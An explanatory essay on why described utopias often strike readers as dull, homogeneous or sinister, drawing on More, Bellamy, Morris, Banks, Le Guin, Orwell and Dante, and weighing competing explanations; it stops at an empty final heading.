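# Why described utopias strike readers as boring, sinister or unappealing

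## What is a utopia, and what do readers object to?

A utopia is a described society that its author presents as far better than the reader's own. The word comes from the title of a 1516 book by Thomas More, an English lawyer and humanist, about an island where nobody owns property or handles money. Writers have described ideal societies ever since, and many readers say they would not want to live in one. Some find these societies boring, some find them sinister, and others find them unappealing but have trouble saying why. This reaction needs explaining because the writers were trying to describe something good, and often included things that nearly everybody wants.

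### The word and its relatives

More formed the name Utopia from the Greek *ou*, "not", and *topos*, "place", so it means "no place". Interesting Literature's *The Curious Literary Origins of the Word ‘Utopia’* (2025) explains that the first syllable sounds just like *eu*, "good" or "well", so a listener may hear "good place" instead. The four editions that More had a hand in, from 1516 to 1518, made the pun explicit with a short poem in which the island boasts of outdoing Plato's city and gives its rightful name as "Eutopie", a place of felicity. The poem is signed Anemolius, "the windy one", who may well have been More, according to the notes in The Open Utopia's *Anemolius, a Short Meter of Utopia*. Until publication More called the book *Nusquama*, Latin for "nowhere". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas More* says the Greek title was perhaps the idea of his friend Erasmus,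 who saw the book through the press.

In Thomas More's *Utopia*, everyone on the island works at a useful trade for six hours a day and has plenty of time to study. Thirty households at a time eat together in a common hall. They make chamber pots out of gold. A traveller describes all this to a character named after More. At the end, that character objects to the common property but admits that he would be glad to see some Utopian features at home.

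Scholars define a utopia by its author's intention. *A Short History of Utopian Studies* (Peter Fitting, 2009) sets out the standard definitions, which come from Lyman Tower Sargent, the field's leading bibliographer. A utopia is a described society that the author intended readers of the time to view as considerably better than their own, so it is still a utopia even if every reader hates it. More's island qualifies, and so does *Walden Two* (1948), a novel about a planned community by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. A dystopia is a described society that the author intended those readers to view as considerably worse than their own. Dystopias include false utopias such as Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), where many of the characters loudly proclaim how wonderful everything is.

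Sargent uses "eutopia" for any imaginary society that the author offers as better. Some recent writers on the future use it for a world that really is much better, whether or not it sounds so. The second sense is more useful because it names what a utopia tries, and perhaps fails, to depict. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) set a demanding threshold of at least 90% of the value of the best future that humanity could feasibly reach. The present day, as seen from a thousand years ago, is a looser example. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky thinks that our world is probably much better on the whole than theirs, but that a description of it could easily have sounded like "a horrible dystopia" to most people then.

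### Three questions that readers run together

Someone who calls a utopia bad may mean that they don't enjoy reading about it, that they wouldn't want to live there, or that it isn't a better world than ours.

A person can think a utopia would make a dull novel and still want to live in it. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote a series of science fiction novels about the Culture, a spacefaring civilisation in which everybody has enough of everything and nobody needs money. When Time asked him, in the interview *Iain Banks*, whether he thought of the Culture as a utopia and whether he would live in it, he replied, "Good grief yes, to both!" Yet he set many of the stories on what he called its "barbarous peripheries", or in wartime. He told io9 that life in the Culture is mostly "totally, boringly peaceful", and that books that did nothing but praise it would "induce nothing but yawns".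 He told The Courier that "you can't write an interesting novel about a utopia". Banks is not a neutral judge of his own invention, but the example only has to show that one person can hold these views without contradicting himself.

In *Serious Stories*, on the site Read the Sequences, the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky lists tragedies such as the *Iliad*, *Romeo and Juliet* and *The Godfather* among the truly great stories, but observes that we do not want to live that sort of life.

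Readers can also think a society is better than their own without wanting to live there, or want to live in one that is seriously flawed. In Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Benjamin Franklin lands in the early 21st century. Yudkowsky thinks he would probably agree that life had improved but would still be "amazed, disgusted, and frightened". Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all free and wonderfully happy. Many readers would presumably gladly move there, but it might contain a grave moral wrong that its citizens overlook, such as the mistreatment of digital beings they own as property. Such a world could lose a large part of its possible value even though everybody in it got most of what they wanted.

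Whether a future makes a good story can still be related to whether it would be good to live in. Yudkowsky used to assume that a perfect future would be the end of all stories, which sounded like a problem for novelists. He could not think of a single story he would want to read about a certain future, and later suspected that this might have pointed him to why he would not want to live in it.

### Dull, homogeneous and alien

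The English satirist Max Beerbohm summed up the complaint in a couplet that Yudkowsky placed at the head of *31 Laws of Fun* (2009). The speaker, shown around Utopia, says, "I beg your pardon, I thought it was Hell." Beerbohm meant the lines for a copy of More's, Shaw's, Wells's, Plato's "or Anybody's" book.

Karnofsky's main example is Skinner's *Walden Two*. Members of its community work four hours a day on average and choose where they work. They can take on unpleasant jobs in exchange for extra leisure, they eat and sleep well, and they spend the rest of their time on music, literature, chess and tennis. Karnofsky grants that each sentence of this description sounds, in a sense, like an improvement on life today for most people. But together the sentences made him picture "fake-seeming smiles everywhere", people playing half-hearted tennis while wondering what it was all for, and a vague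 pressure not to complain. His impression worsened, and he thought of *Brave New World*, as he read that the community raises its children communally, treats personal thanks as taboo and has a "Walden Code" of self-control, with counsellors to help members follow it.

Karnofsky was reacting to Wikipedia's summary of the novel, and a summary of almost any novel is flat, so the summary may account for some of the deadness. But other people have noticed the same pattern of good parts and an unattractive whole. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that the current world without childhood leukaemia "seems just better", but that if you keep adding improvements you eventually reach a world that is no longer appealing. He compared this to plastic surgery, where removing a wart probably improves a face but a long series of further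 corrections may not. *Visualizing Utopia*, the sequel to Karnofsky's first essay, has a similar starting point, which is today's world unchanged except for the absence of cancer. Hardly anyone would object to that world or find it inspiring.

What goes wrong between the single improvement and the finished utopia? Karnofsky sorts the trouble under three headings.

Readers object that utopias are **dull** because they lack conflict and challenge. Earlier critics, including George Orwell in a 1943 essay, mostly had this complaint in mind. Karnofsky extends it to humour, which is often at somebody's expense, and to friendship, since friends grow close by getting through difficulties together or just by suffering them. Much of his own attention also goes to things he is hopeful or nervous about. When he imagines a world with little room for any of this, he imagines his friendships being different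 too, which may explain the fake smiles.

Readers find described utopias **homogeneous**. A specific picture of daily life has to contain specific activities, and any one way of living appeals to only a small fraction of people. Today's world holds a great many ways of living at once, and an author can hardly portray them all. So the reader assumes everyone in the utopia lives the one way described, and concludes that someone must be enforcing it. Karnofsky thinks this is why utopias so often feel totalitarian, and perhaps why false utopias are so popular in fiction. Huxley's trick of turning a utopia into a dystopia may be one that "writes itself". An author can avoid the problem by promising freedom and leaving daily life blank, but then the reader has little to picture or want.

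Karnofsky's explanation of why utopias seem **alien** combines two separate ideas. First, people value many things about their present lives that they could not list if asked, and an invented world always has less detail than a real one, so something seems to be missing. Second, most people are conservative about change. They are used to improving things one step at a time, and a world "too many steps away" makes them uncomfortable however much detail the author adds.

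Karnofsky is only one reader, but others share his reaction to some extent. When he surveyed several hundred people, every utopia he showed them averaged below 4 on a 5-point scale.

### Four explanations

Those headings group the complaints but don't explain what causes them. A world can sound dull because the writing is dull or because the world itself is. There are four competing explanations for the complaints.

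The first explanation is that the worlds are fine but badly described. Karnofsky leans this way. He blames "structural issues" with describing utopias and does not think the idea itself is "fundamentally doomed". If he is right, better writing should make utopias more appealing, and an equally bare summary of a real, well-loved town should sound nearly as lifeless as *Walden Two*.

Readers may instead be noticing real defects in the worlds described. Perhaps a life without struggle is a worse life, and perhaps a community in which nobody complains is as oppressive as it looks. In that case, better prose should not help, since a vivid account of a bad place only makes its defects easier to see. Restoring whatever the world lacks should remove the objection. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about flaws that a utopia's citizens might never see, and most readers would probably miss them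 too. A utopia could therefore be badly flawed for reasons unrelated to why people dislike it.

Another explanation is that readers recoil because the world described is unfamiliar, in which case they would recoil from a eutopia as well. If so, dislike should grow the more that world differs from the reader's own, and shrink with exposure. Yudkowsky holds that a successful future would discomfort us "because it is better", but he thinks existing utopias are dull because their writers made them safe and reassuring. Karnofsky notes that many things about the modern world would horrify someone from 300 years ago, who might feel all right about them after living through the whole period one step at a time. He still calls it "entirely justified" to resist a very different world when one has not been through the steps that lead to it.

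The last candidate explanation, unsettled preference, is that readers have no stable ranking of ideal worlds against which to judge a description. Bostrom's remarks point in this direction, though he does not go so far. He says that our goals depend on where we are now, and that if we picture a situation in which none of our projects apply, we seem to be contemplating "somebody else's life". Readers without a stable ranking can still answer a question about utopia, but their answers may depend more on how the question is phrased than on what they already wanted.

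| Explanation | What better writing should do | What years of living there should do | What neutral rewording should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor description | Remove most of the dislike | Surprise newcomers pleasantly | Little, if the new version is no more vivid |
| Real defect | Nothing, or make the dislike sharper | Leave residents missing something, unless they have forgotten it | Little |
| Unfamiliarity | Help a bit, by making the place easier to imagine | Wear the dislike away | Little, unless the new words make the world sound closer to home |
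| Unsettled preference | Shift verdicts without fixing them | Produce new preferences, in no predictable direction | Change verdicts, sometimes reversing them |

Some of these explanations are hard to tell apart in practice. Poor description and unsettled preference both imply that wording matters. If description is the problem, a good account should win most readers over and keep them, whereas readers with no settled preference should change their minds again at the next rephrasing. If a utopia has real defects or is merely unfamiliar, readers should still object to it when it is well described. Objections due to unfamiliarity ought to fade with time, but objections to real defects may fade too, because people get used to defects, as the citizens of *Brave New World* have.

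The explanations can also all be partly true, even of one reader and one book. Someone might dislike the smiles in *Walden Two* because a summary mentioned no other expressions, the Walden Code because it really is a bad way to run a community, and the communal nurseries because nobody they know grew up in one. The same reader might rate the whole community higher a week later if it were described under the heading "four-hour working day".

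## Have readers always disliked utopias?

Readers have not always disliked utopias. Some utopias have sold hundreds of thousands of copies, and a few inspired readers to try to build the society in the book. Others bored or repelled people, and many appealed to some readers while boring or repelling others. This record disproves the claim that every described utopia fails. It is much weaker evidence of whether people would want to live in one, because people buy books for many reasons and reviewers judge the writing as well as the world.

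### Bellamy's clubs

The best evidence that utopias have attracted readers comes from *Looking Backward: 2000–1887*, which the Massachusetts novelist Edward Bellamy published in 1888. Its narrator, Julian West, falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes up in 2000. His host, Dr Leete, spends most of the book explaining how the new society works. The nation owns all industry, everyone gets an equal share of what it produces, and people serve in an "industrial army" until they retire at 45. The change happened peacefully, as companies merged into larger and larger trusts until the nation took them all over.

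Bellamy's *Looking Backward* sold half a million copies by 1891, and its fans formed over 162 clubs to promote its ideas, according to Jacobin's *Bellamy and Morris’s Dueling Utopias* (2025). *A biography of Edward Bellamy (1850-1897)* notes that several experimental communities followed in the 1890s. Very few novels have readers who try to bring about the society described. The literary scholar Decker, in *Edward Bellamy, Looking Backward 2000–1887 (1888)*, counts the philosopher John Dewey and the economist Thorstein Veblen among the thinkers the novel influenced.

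Bellamy's timing helped, because his first readers lived with strikes, monopolies and eighty-hour weeks, and he offered them a way out that required no revolution. Later readers have liked the book too, but it seems to have moved them less. Moylan (2004), in *Reading Utopia, Reading Utopian Readers*, reports on a study that the literary scholar Kenneth Roemer began in 1983. Roemer collected responses from 733 readers of *Looking Backward*, most of them students. Of these, 75% said they would like to read a book like it again, 77% would recommend it and 81% thought it was still relevant. But 60% said it had not changed their views about society, and 73% said it had not changed their views about themselves.

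Students may be kinder than other readers to a book a teacher has given them. None of those questions was about whether they would want to live in Bellamy's Boston.

### Morris's objection

William Morris, the English poet, designer and socialist, would not have wanted to live in Bellamy's utopia. In his 1889 review, *Looking Backward*, he wrote that Bellamy gave the impression of "a huge standing army, tightly drilled", forced by some mysterious fate to produce wares for every caprice. He thought Bellamy could imagine nothing better than a "machine-life" in a big city. Bellamy wanted to make work tolerable by using machines to reduce it, but Morris thought people would always find new things to want and that the real aim was to make work a pleasure. He was also appalled by compulsory retirement ("think of a man of forty-five changing all his habits suddenly").

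This sounds like the modern complaint that utopias are regimented and dead. But Morris also granted that Bellamy's ideal, if anyone could realise it, "would be a great improvement on the present society", even though he recoiled from it. He worried that some readers would react the same way and conclude that if this was socialism, they would not help to bring it about.

Then he wrote a utopia of his own, *News from Nowhere*, serialised in 1890. The memoir *William Morris and the Early Days of the Socialist Movement* says he meant it as a "counterblast" to Bellamy. The novel's narrator wakes up in a future England of small self-governing communities, where people take what they need from the shops without paying and work because they enjoy it. They build beautiful things and row up the Thames to help with the hay.

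Bellamy reviewed it in turn, in a friendly notice headed *News from Nowhere* (1891). He called the book "exceedingly well worth reading" but found Morris "provokingly silent" on how the economy worked. He asked who ran the railways if there was no administration beyond the town, and how these people made ends meet. He also objected to Morris's portrayal of America as a backward country that the English pitied.

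The most famous attack on a popular utopia came from Morris, who badly wanted a different one. He wrote that the only safe way to read a utopia is as "the expression of the temperament of its author", and that Bellamy's temperament was "that of many thousands of people". If he was right, any detailed utopia should delight some readers and depress others, and the depressed ones need not be against utopias in general. This fits both the complaint that described utopias are homogeneous and the idea that readers notice real defects. In Bellamy's Boston, for example, a man who persistently refuses to work is kept in solitary confinement on bread and water until he gives in.

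### Ecotopia and the Culture

Twenty-five publishers rejected *Ecotopia* (1975), by the Californian writer Ernest Callenbach, according to Common Dreams (2012), so Callenbach published it himself. Reviewers ignored it at first and it spread by word of mouth, as The Well-read Naturalist recounts. In the novel, Washington, Oregon and northern California have left the United States and formed an ecological state. William Weston, a sceptical American reporter, arrives in 1999 to write about the place and subvert it if he can, but he ends up staying.

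*Ecotopia* sold remarkably well for a self-published novel, though estimates vary. SF Encyclopedia's *Callenbach, Ernest* cites a mid-1980s report of more than 300,000 copies. *Revisiting the Future of Ecotopia* (Halbur, 2008) quotes about 400,000 for the United States, and Common Dreams puts the total at nearly a million by 2012. Some of the variation comes from different dates and territories.

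Some readers have also wanted to live in the utopias they read about. In 1989, students at a San Diego high school told Callenbach that they wanted to live in a society like the one he had imagined. In *Portland Ecotopia* (2008), a blogger remembers being "rapt" at the description of the society but "appalled" by the wooden plot. The blogger moved to Portland, Oregon, in 1997, perhaps looking for some of the same spirit, and thinks that "in a way, I found it".

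The two are harder to tell apart in Banks's Culture, a civilisation of about thirty trillion people spread thinly across the galaxy. Most live on enormous ships or artificial rings in space. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run these habitats, and simpler machines that cannot suffer do the drudgery. Banks says in *A few notes on The Culture* that human labour there has become indistinguishable from play or a hobby. People can switch off pain, change sex over the course of a year, and release mood-altering drugs from their glands with no hangover or addiction. SF Encyclopedia's *Banks, Iain M* quotes a line from the novels: "anybody anytime could experience anything anywhere for nothing".

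Iain M. Banks's Culture is appealing because it removes most of what people complain about in their own lives and prescribes little in its place, so a reader who dislikes one pastime can imagine another. Banks called it his "secular heaven" in a 2008 CNN interview. *Would you like to live in the Culture?* (2008), a blog post that quotes him, notes that some people call the Culture dystopian, though the blogger "never found it that way". The economist John Quiggin has recommended Banks's work among the best books on utopia, according to Five Books' *Books by Iain M Banks*.

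*A Political History of the Future* (2018), a critic's blog post about Banks's Culture novels, calls it an "ever-baffling question" whether readers are meant to be on the Culture's side. In *Ambiguous Utopia*, published in The New Atlantis, the critic Alan Jacobs notices hidden cruelties and open desires for universal domination in a society that Banks keeps calling nice. But Jacobs thinks these oddities are partly an inevitable result of writing novels about the Culture. Since Banks built his plots around spies, misfits and interventions that went wrong, a reader who finds the Culture sinister may be reacting to a highly unrepresentative sample of it.

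*Star Trek* raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Since 1966 its television series and films have shown a future in which humanity has overcome war between nations and, in the later series, poverty and the need for money. Viewers have loved it for decades, and their letters helped to keep the original series on the air in 1968. But they have seen little of the utopian Earth, because most episodes follow a ship that has left it. Gene Roddenberry, its creator, wanted the crew of *The Next Generation* (1987) to get along, and several of its writers complained that this left them little to work with. A later series, *Deep Space Nine*, takes place on a station near a disputed border, where the commander remarks that it is easy to be a saint in paradise. The popularity of *Star Trek* shows that a utopian background doesn't put viewers off, but not that they would choose to live on that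 Earth without the adventures in space.

### Wells, and Huxley's *Island*

H. G. Wells wrote utopias for about forty years and drew a great deal of abuse for them. Morton (1952), in *The English Utopia*, describes the typical Wellsian future as "a sterilised, hygienic, cellophane world". He suspects that Wells wrote so many utopias because Wells himself found none of them convincing. He also complains that Wells surrounds people with every kind of mechanical marvel while they "continue to talk and act like turnips". E. M. Forster described his story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live alone in underground cells and a machine supplies everything, as a reaction to one of Wells's earlier heavens. Huxley began *Brave New World* as a parody of Wells's *Men Like Gods* (1923).

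The list is formidable, but everyone on it is a writer. Morton was also a Marxist, and he objected above all that an enlightened minority imposes every Wellsian utopia on the masses, while the working class has no part in making it. Even Morton says that a whole generation in England regarded Wells as the leading apostle of progress. Around 1907 two young admirers, Harold Monro and Maurice Browne, named a small publishing house the Samurai Press after the samurai, the voluntary ruling order in *A Modern Utopia* (1905). No study like Roemer's exists for Wells's ordinary readers.

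*Island* (1962), Aldous Huxley's last novel, is a better test because Huxley had already written one of the world's most famous dystopias. Will Farnaby, a cynical journalist, washes up on the island of Pala, whose people combine Western science with Buddhist practice. They teach children to pay attention to their own experience and let any child unhappy at home move in with another family for a while. Farnaby slowly comes to admire their way of life. In the last pages, troops from a neighbouring dictatorship invade with the help of Pala's own young ruler.

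The critic Frank Kermode thought *Island* must be one of the worst novels ever written, and Huxley himself worried that the story had too many ideas to carry. The book found admirers, especially in the counterculture of the 1960s, but it has never come close to the fame of *Brave New World*. This is weak evidence that readers prefer bad worlds to good ones, because it comes from two books, thirty years apart, by a writer whose later novels had become more and more like lectures. Kermode was also complaining about the novel, and he could have written the same review even if he thought Pala, the society it describes, would be a pleasant place to live.

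### Utopias that keep moving

Wells anticipated the problem early in *A Modern Utopia*, where he complains that the common fault of utopias is to be "comprehensively jejune". He pictures handsome buildings without character, and crowds of healthy, happy, beautifully dressed people with no personal distinction. He allows that *News from Nowhere* is perhaps an exception.

His remedy was to change what a utopia is supposed to be. Before Darwin, he says, writers imagined perfect and static states, in which people had won a balance of happiness for ever against disorder. A modern utopia "must be not static but kinetic". It should be "a hopeful stage, leading to a long ascent of stages". Wells had several things in mind:

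- Each generation differs from the last, so no arrangement can suit everybody permanently, and institutions have to allow for their own revision.
- People differ from one another and will go on competing, failing and falling out. A utopia has to provide for its drunkards and its stupid people, and cannot assume that everybody has become good.
- Progress depends on a few inventive and difficult people, so administrators must leave them room.
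- The utopia has to cover a whole planet, because in an age of fast travel and modern weapons no island could keep the world out for long.

A kinetic utopia should seem less dull, because its people still have something to do, and less sinister, because nobody has declared it finished. Yet Morton accuses Wells of the very fault he set out to avoid. The samurai sort people into four types of mind, and Morton points out that the types never change. Because technology advances while human nature stays the same, Morton thinks the progress is merely "quantitative", something that happens outside people. I think he is at least right that change is easier to announce than to portray. *A Modern Utopia* says that its world will develop, but mostly describes how it runs now.

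Several novelists of the 1970s portrayed the change. In 1986 Moylan, who reviewed Roemer's study, called their books "critical utopias", meaning fictional good societies shown with faults, disputes and an unfinished history. In Marge Piercy's *Woman on the Edge of Time* (1976), for instance, the people of the good future are still fighting a war, and that future may never come about. The best-known critical utopia is Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974), which later editions subtitle *An Ambiguous Utopia*.

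The novel is about two worlds that orbit each other. About 170 years before the story, roughly a million anarchists left the rich planet Urras and settled on its dry, barren moon, Anarres. They have no government, no prisons, no money and almost no private property. A computer suggests jobs, and anyone may refuse them. People share what they have, and when the harvests fail, they all go hungry.

Le Guin then shows what has gone wrong. Shevek, a brilliant physicist, cannot publish his work without the approval of Sabul, a jealous senior colleague who wants his own name on it. Nobody gave Sabul this power. He has it because he is there when decisions are made. Shevek's friend Tirin writes a satirical play, meets general disapproval, is given a series of miserable work postings and ends up in an asylum. No law forbids anything that either man does, but their neighbours' opinion controls them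 as a police force would. Since Anarres officially has no rulers, it is hard to say whom to resist. When Shevek decides to visit Urras, a crowd at the spaceport throws stones at him.

Urras is beautiful and comfortable, but its soldiers shoot strikers. Shevek comes to see it as a place where people own things and cannot be free. But the ambassador from Earth, whose own planet is a ruin, tells him that to her Urras is the nearest thing to paradise, and Le Guin does not correct her. Shevek goes home to reopen the argument on Anarres, and the book ends before he finds out how he will be received.

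*The Dispossessed* avoids several complaints about utopias. Anarres is a hard place to live and its people disagree about what it is for, so it isn't dull. The book is openly about the pressure to conform there, so it doesn't present a society of fake smiles. It won both the Hugo and the Nebula, the two main awards in American science fiction. Timberg (2009), a journalist who wrote about *Ecotopia* for the *New York Times*, reread both novels at about the same time and thought Callenbach's was less well written and less nuanced.

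But Le Guin gave up some of Anarres's appeal for these advantages. The moon is poor, and a reader can admire its people without wanting to join them. The novel's awards show that readers and fellow writers thought highly of it, but not how many would choose to live on Anarres. According to Moylan, Roemer also wonders whether the attention that the utopias of the 1970s give to personal relationships marks a long retreat from the belief that the public can remake society. Bellamy's book was much cruder, but it had led people to found clubs.

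### Do readers like the society or the story?

Three features recur in the utopias that people have liked: the society faces trouble, often at its border; it has faults; and readers can see a path to it from where they are.

| Work | Source of trouble | Path from the reader's present | Evidence that readers liked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Looking Backward* | Julian's confusion and his nightmares of 1887 | Trusts merge until the nation owns everything | Huge sales, political clubs |
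| *Ecotopia* | A hostile neighbour and a suspicious visitor | Three western states secede | Large sales, some who wanted to live there |
| Culture novels | Wars and interventions abroad | None | A long, popular series, some who would move there |
| *The Dispossessed* | Scarcity, conformity and the planet next door | A revolutionary movement emigrates | Major awards |
| *Island* | An invasion and a treacherous heir | A doctor and a king begin reforms | Some devoted readers, poor reviews |

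An outside threat, a sceptical visitor and a history of reform don't guarantee that readers will like a utopia. Huxley's *Island* has all three, and critics still found it a slog. Successful utopias can also lack such features. Banks's Culture offers no path for reaching it. In an interview with Roberts (2014), Banks said the Culture was "the place we might hope to get to" but doubted that human beings could manage even a modest utopia without changing their genes. Bellamy admits few faults in his future Boston, which he thought was splendid. These examples also come from a handful of famous books. Most failed utopias have been forgotten, so we can't check whether they lacked the same features.

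Roemer found that readers cope better with a strange world when the book also gives them something familiar, such as a love story or a character they can identify with. In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, Julian West falls in love with Dr Leete's daughter Edith, who reassures him whenever the new century overwhelms him. Familiar elements like these give readers a reason to keep reading long enough to consider the society, even though they don't make the society any better.

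The evidence on whether readers like the society or the story differs from book to book. Morris was sure that Bellamy's readers cared about "the serious essay" and not the "slight" romance around it. Bellamy had admitted in his preface that he included the romance to make the instruction easier to take. The blogger who moved to Portland felt the same way about *Ecotopia*. These books succeeded largely because of the worlds they described, despite rather clumsy stories. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people enjoy a utopia only when something exciting happens just outside it.

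People probably like the Culture and *Star Trek* mostly for the stories. Banks told GamesRadar+, in *From The Archives*, that much of the interest in his novels lies where the Culture "departs from the way it ought to behave". Someone who has read all of them has spent far more time with mercenaries and scheming spaceships than with contented citizens. But a show can also keep an audience without violence. In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky suggests that the best way to get a feel for a mild utopia is to watch ordinary television in which nobody is poor or in danger, such as *The Great British Baking Show*, where the contestants still care very much about their cakes. He admits that it takes some mental gymnastics to see the programme as a utopia, and that you won't want to live there if you don't like the people.

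Hardly any of this evidence comes from asking a broad range of people where they would like to live. Banks told CNN that his utopia was his own idea and that he hadn't "done a study" to find out what other people's personal utopias would be.

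## Are utopias dull because stories and happiness need trouble?

Trouble makes stories easier to write and happiness easier to portray, which partly explains why utopias read badly. It is much less clear that people need trouble to be happy. The best-known discussion of both ideas is George Orwell's essay *Can Socialists Be Happy?*, which also circulates as *Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun*. Orwell published it under the name John Freeman in December 1943 in *Tribune*, a left-wing weekly where he was literary editor.

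### Orwell's essay

Orwell begins with a picture of happiness that he finds convincing. In Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, the Cratchits, a poor clerk's family, sit down to a roast goose and a pudding. According to Lenin's wife, he heard the story on his deathbed and found its sentimentality intolerable. Orwell partly agrees, but he thinks the Cratchits sound happy in a way that the people in Morris's *News from Nowhere* do not. He attributes this to contrast, since the family is still poor but for once has enough to eat, and Christmas will not come again for a year.

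Orwell considers every attempt to describe permanent happiness a failure. He starts with Wells, whose future has no war, poverty, dirt, disease or overwork. Orwell grants that we all want to abolish these things, but he doubts that anyone wants to live in Wells's future. He thinks the desire to avoid "a too-rational and too-comfortable world" is one of the sources of Fascism.

Jonathan Swift is a stronger example because he clearly did not lack talent. Orwell calls the early parts of *Gulliver's Travels* probably the most devastating attack on human society ever written. In the last part, Swift tries to portray a race he admires, the rational horses called Houyhnhnms. They never quarrel, choose their mates on eugenic principles, and seem rather glad to die. Orwell finds them dreary and complains that they are "chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss".

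Religious writers have had the same difficulty. Preachers can terrify a congregation with hell, but they describe heaven with gold, jewels, hymns and words like "bliss". Orwell suggests that the liveliest passage on heaven may be by Tertullian, an early Christian writer who counted watching the tortures of the damned among heaven's chief joys. Purely physical paradises also bore Orwell. Voltaire wrote of a king and his mistress who were always happy, feasting, drinking, hunting and making love, and Orwell suggests that anyone would sicken of that life after a few weeks.

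Orwell concludes that people picture happiness as relief from whatever is troubling them. He compares the creators of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. This would explain why ideas of heaven change from age to age. Overworked and hungry people imagined endless rest in a city paved with gold. Medieval poets sang about spring because it brought milk, vegetables and fresh meat after months of salt pork in a smoky hut. But heaven lasts for ever, so the contrast with hardship fades, and so does the appeal.

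Orwell argues that none of this is awkward for socialists, because their real objective is human brotherhood, not happiness. He says people die in civil wars and secret prisons because they want a world in which human beings love one another, not because they want central heating. He thinks happiness may always be a by-product, and that trying to foresee the better world in detail "merely confuses the issue".

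### Describing, imagining and existing

Orwell writes that human beings cannot describe happiness, and "perhaps" cannot imagine it, except in terms of contrast. In the next paragraph he drops the "perhaps" and refers to mankind's inability to imagine happiness.

His evidence is a survey of books, so it mainly supports the claim about description. Even there he overstates his case, since Bellamy's readers liked the utopia he described enough to found clubs. Some descriptions also fail because the writer made little effort, offering gold, jewels and endless hymns but hardly trying to say what anyone does all day.

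The claim about imagination needs evidence other than lifeless descriptions. People can imagine plenty of things they can't describe, such as the taste of coffee or a friend's voice, so a poet who describes a lifeless heaven may have imagined a better one. Most people can also remember being happy without being relieved about anything, perhaps while absorbed in a game or a long conversation.

Neither claim would show that lasting happiness cannot exist. Orwell more or less admits this when he turns to the war. He says the world wants peace, although it has never had any and cannot accurately define it, and he still calls peace a good objective. If people can reasonably aim at a peace they can't picture, the same could be true of a happy society.

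Orwell's toothache comparison also proves less than he wanted. He says that utopians tried to prolong something that was valuable only because it was temporary. The joy of relief is temporary, and a man whose toothache has stopped will probably soon stop noticing his teeth. But he is better off for as long as the toothache stays away, even though a book about his healthy teeth would be very dull. Nobody would advise him to keep a bad tooth for the contrast. Some philosophers argue that a life with nothing left to put right would itself be boring, but the dullness of books about utopia is not enough to show that.

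### Why plots need something to go wrong

Writers on fiction have a simpler explanation, that plots need conflict. In *Serious Stories*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky quotes the novelist Orson Scott Card ("Stories are about people's pain") and the writing teacher Jack Bickham, who held that every scene must end in disaster. If they are right, Banks had good reason to set his plots outside the peaceful parts of the Culture.

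Some statistical evidence supports their advice. In *Narrative reversals and story success*, Knight, Rocklage and Bart (2024) analysed nearly 30,000 films, television episodes, novels and fundraising pitches. For the films, they scored the words in the subtitles from very negative to very positive, averaged the scores over five-minute stretches, and counted the points where the story turned from good to bad or back again. A typical film had about 14 reversals. Across 3,713 films, going from the fewest reversals to the most was associated with a rise of about 1.4 stars in a film's IMDb rating. Films with more positive wording overall had lower ratings, after allowing for budget, genre, length and other differences.

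However, the number and size of the reversals together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, and the link between the number of reversals and ratings halved when the researchers added those controls. The result is also better evidence that stories need change than that they need misery. A film that is dreadful throughout has few reversals, and so does a utopia that stays equally pleasant for 300 pages.

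Dante's *Divine Comedy*, written in the early fourteenth century, allows an unusually fair comparison of hell and heaven, because the *Inferno* and the *Paradiso* share a poet, a verse form and a narrator. Most readers seem to prefer the *Inferno*, where they meet Francesca, blown about forever beside the lover who died with her, and Count Ugolino, who gnaws the skull of the archbishop who starved him and his children. The souls in heaven are at peace. When Dante asks one of them, Piccarda, whether she would like a higher place, she smiles and explains that she wants only what she has, which makes it hard to continue her story.

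The *Paradiso* also becomes more gripping when it includes trouble. Dante's ancestor Cacciaguida warns him that he will be exiled and will learn how salty other people's bread tastes, and St Peter turns red with anger at the corruption of the popes. This fits the theory about conflict, but the two books differ in other ways. The *Paradiso* contains long lessons in theology and astronomy, including one on the dark patches on the moon, and Dante keeps saying that words fail him. Readers might find that difficult even if the poem contained more suffering. The poem also has passionate admirers. T. S. Eliot thought that modern readers were prejudiced against blessedness as a subject for poetry. Dante himself, unlike Piccarda, has something to strive for in heaven, because he must learn to bear more and more light.

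Hardly anyone who prefers reading the *Inferno* to the *Paradiso* would rather live in Hell. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky considers and rejects an argument that a good life must contain some pain. The argument is that a world without pain contains no stories worth reading, and that you wouldn't want to live in a world you wouldn't want to read about. He rejects it because people go for years without being shot at by assassins, and their lives don't seem emptier for it.

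Yudkowsky suggests that great stories rely so heavily on pain because pain is easier to produce. One kick can cause a more intense feeling in a second than a skilled lover can in hours. Readers also feel a character's emotions only faintly, so writers have to exaggerate everything, and perhaps "happiness can't shout loud enough". If so, utopias are dull because of a limit on what writing can convey, which is a version of the poor-description explanation.

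Yudkowsky also considers whether stories need only striving, which might not have to hurt. He says this might be testable, and Karnofsky's example of *The Great British Baking Show* is perhaps an informal test. Yudkowsky's advice to authors in *31 Laws of Fun* is more cautious. He says fiction can't eliminate pain entirely, but life will never be boringly easy for characters "so long as they can make things difficult for each other".

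A story in which everything goes right affects Yudkowsky like a fingernail on a blackboard, and he wonders whether a life like that would have the same effect. He compares two futures. In one, proposed by the philosopher David Pearce, biotechnology abolishes suffering, and different degrees of bliss motivate people instead. The other still has broken legs and broken hearts "but no broken people". He prefers the second, but admits that he may just be afraid of the larger change.

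### Do people get used to a good life?

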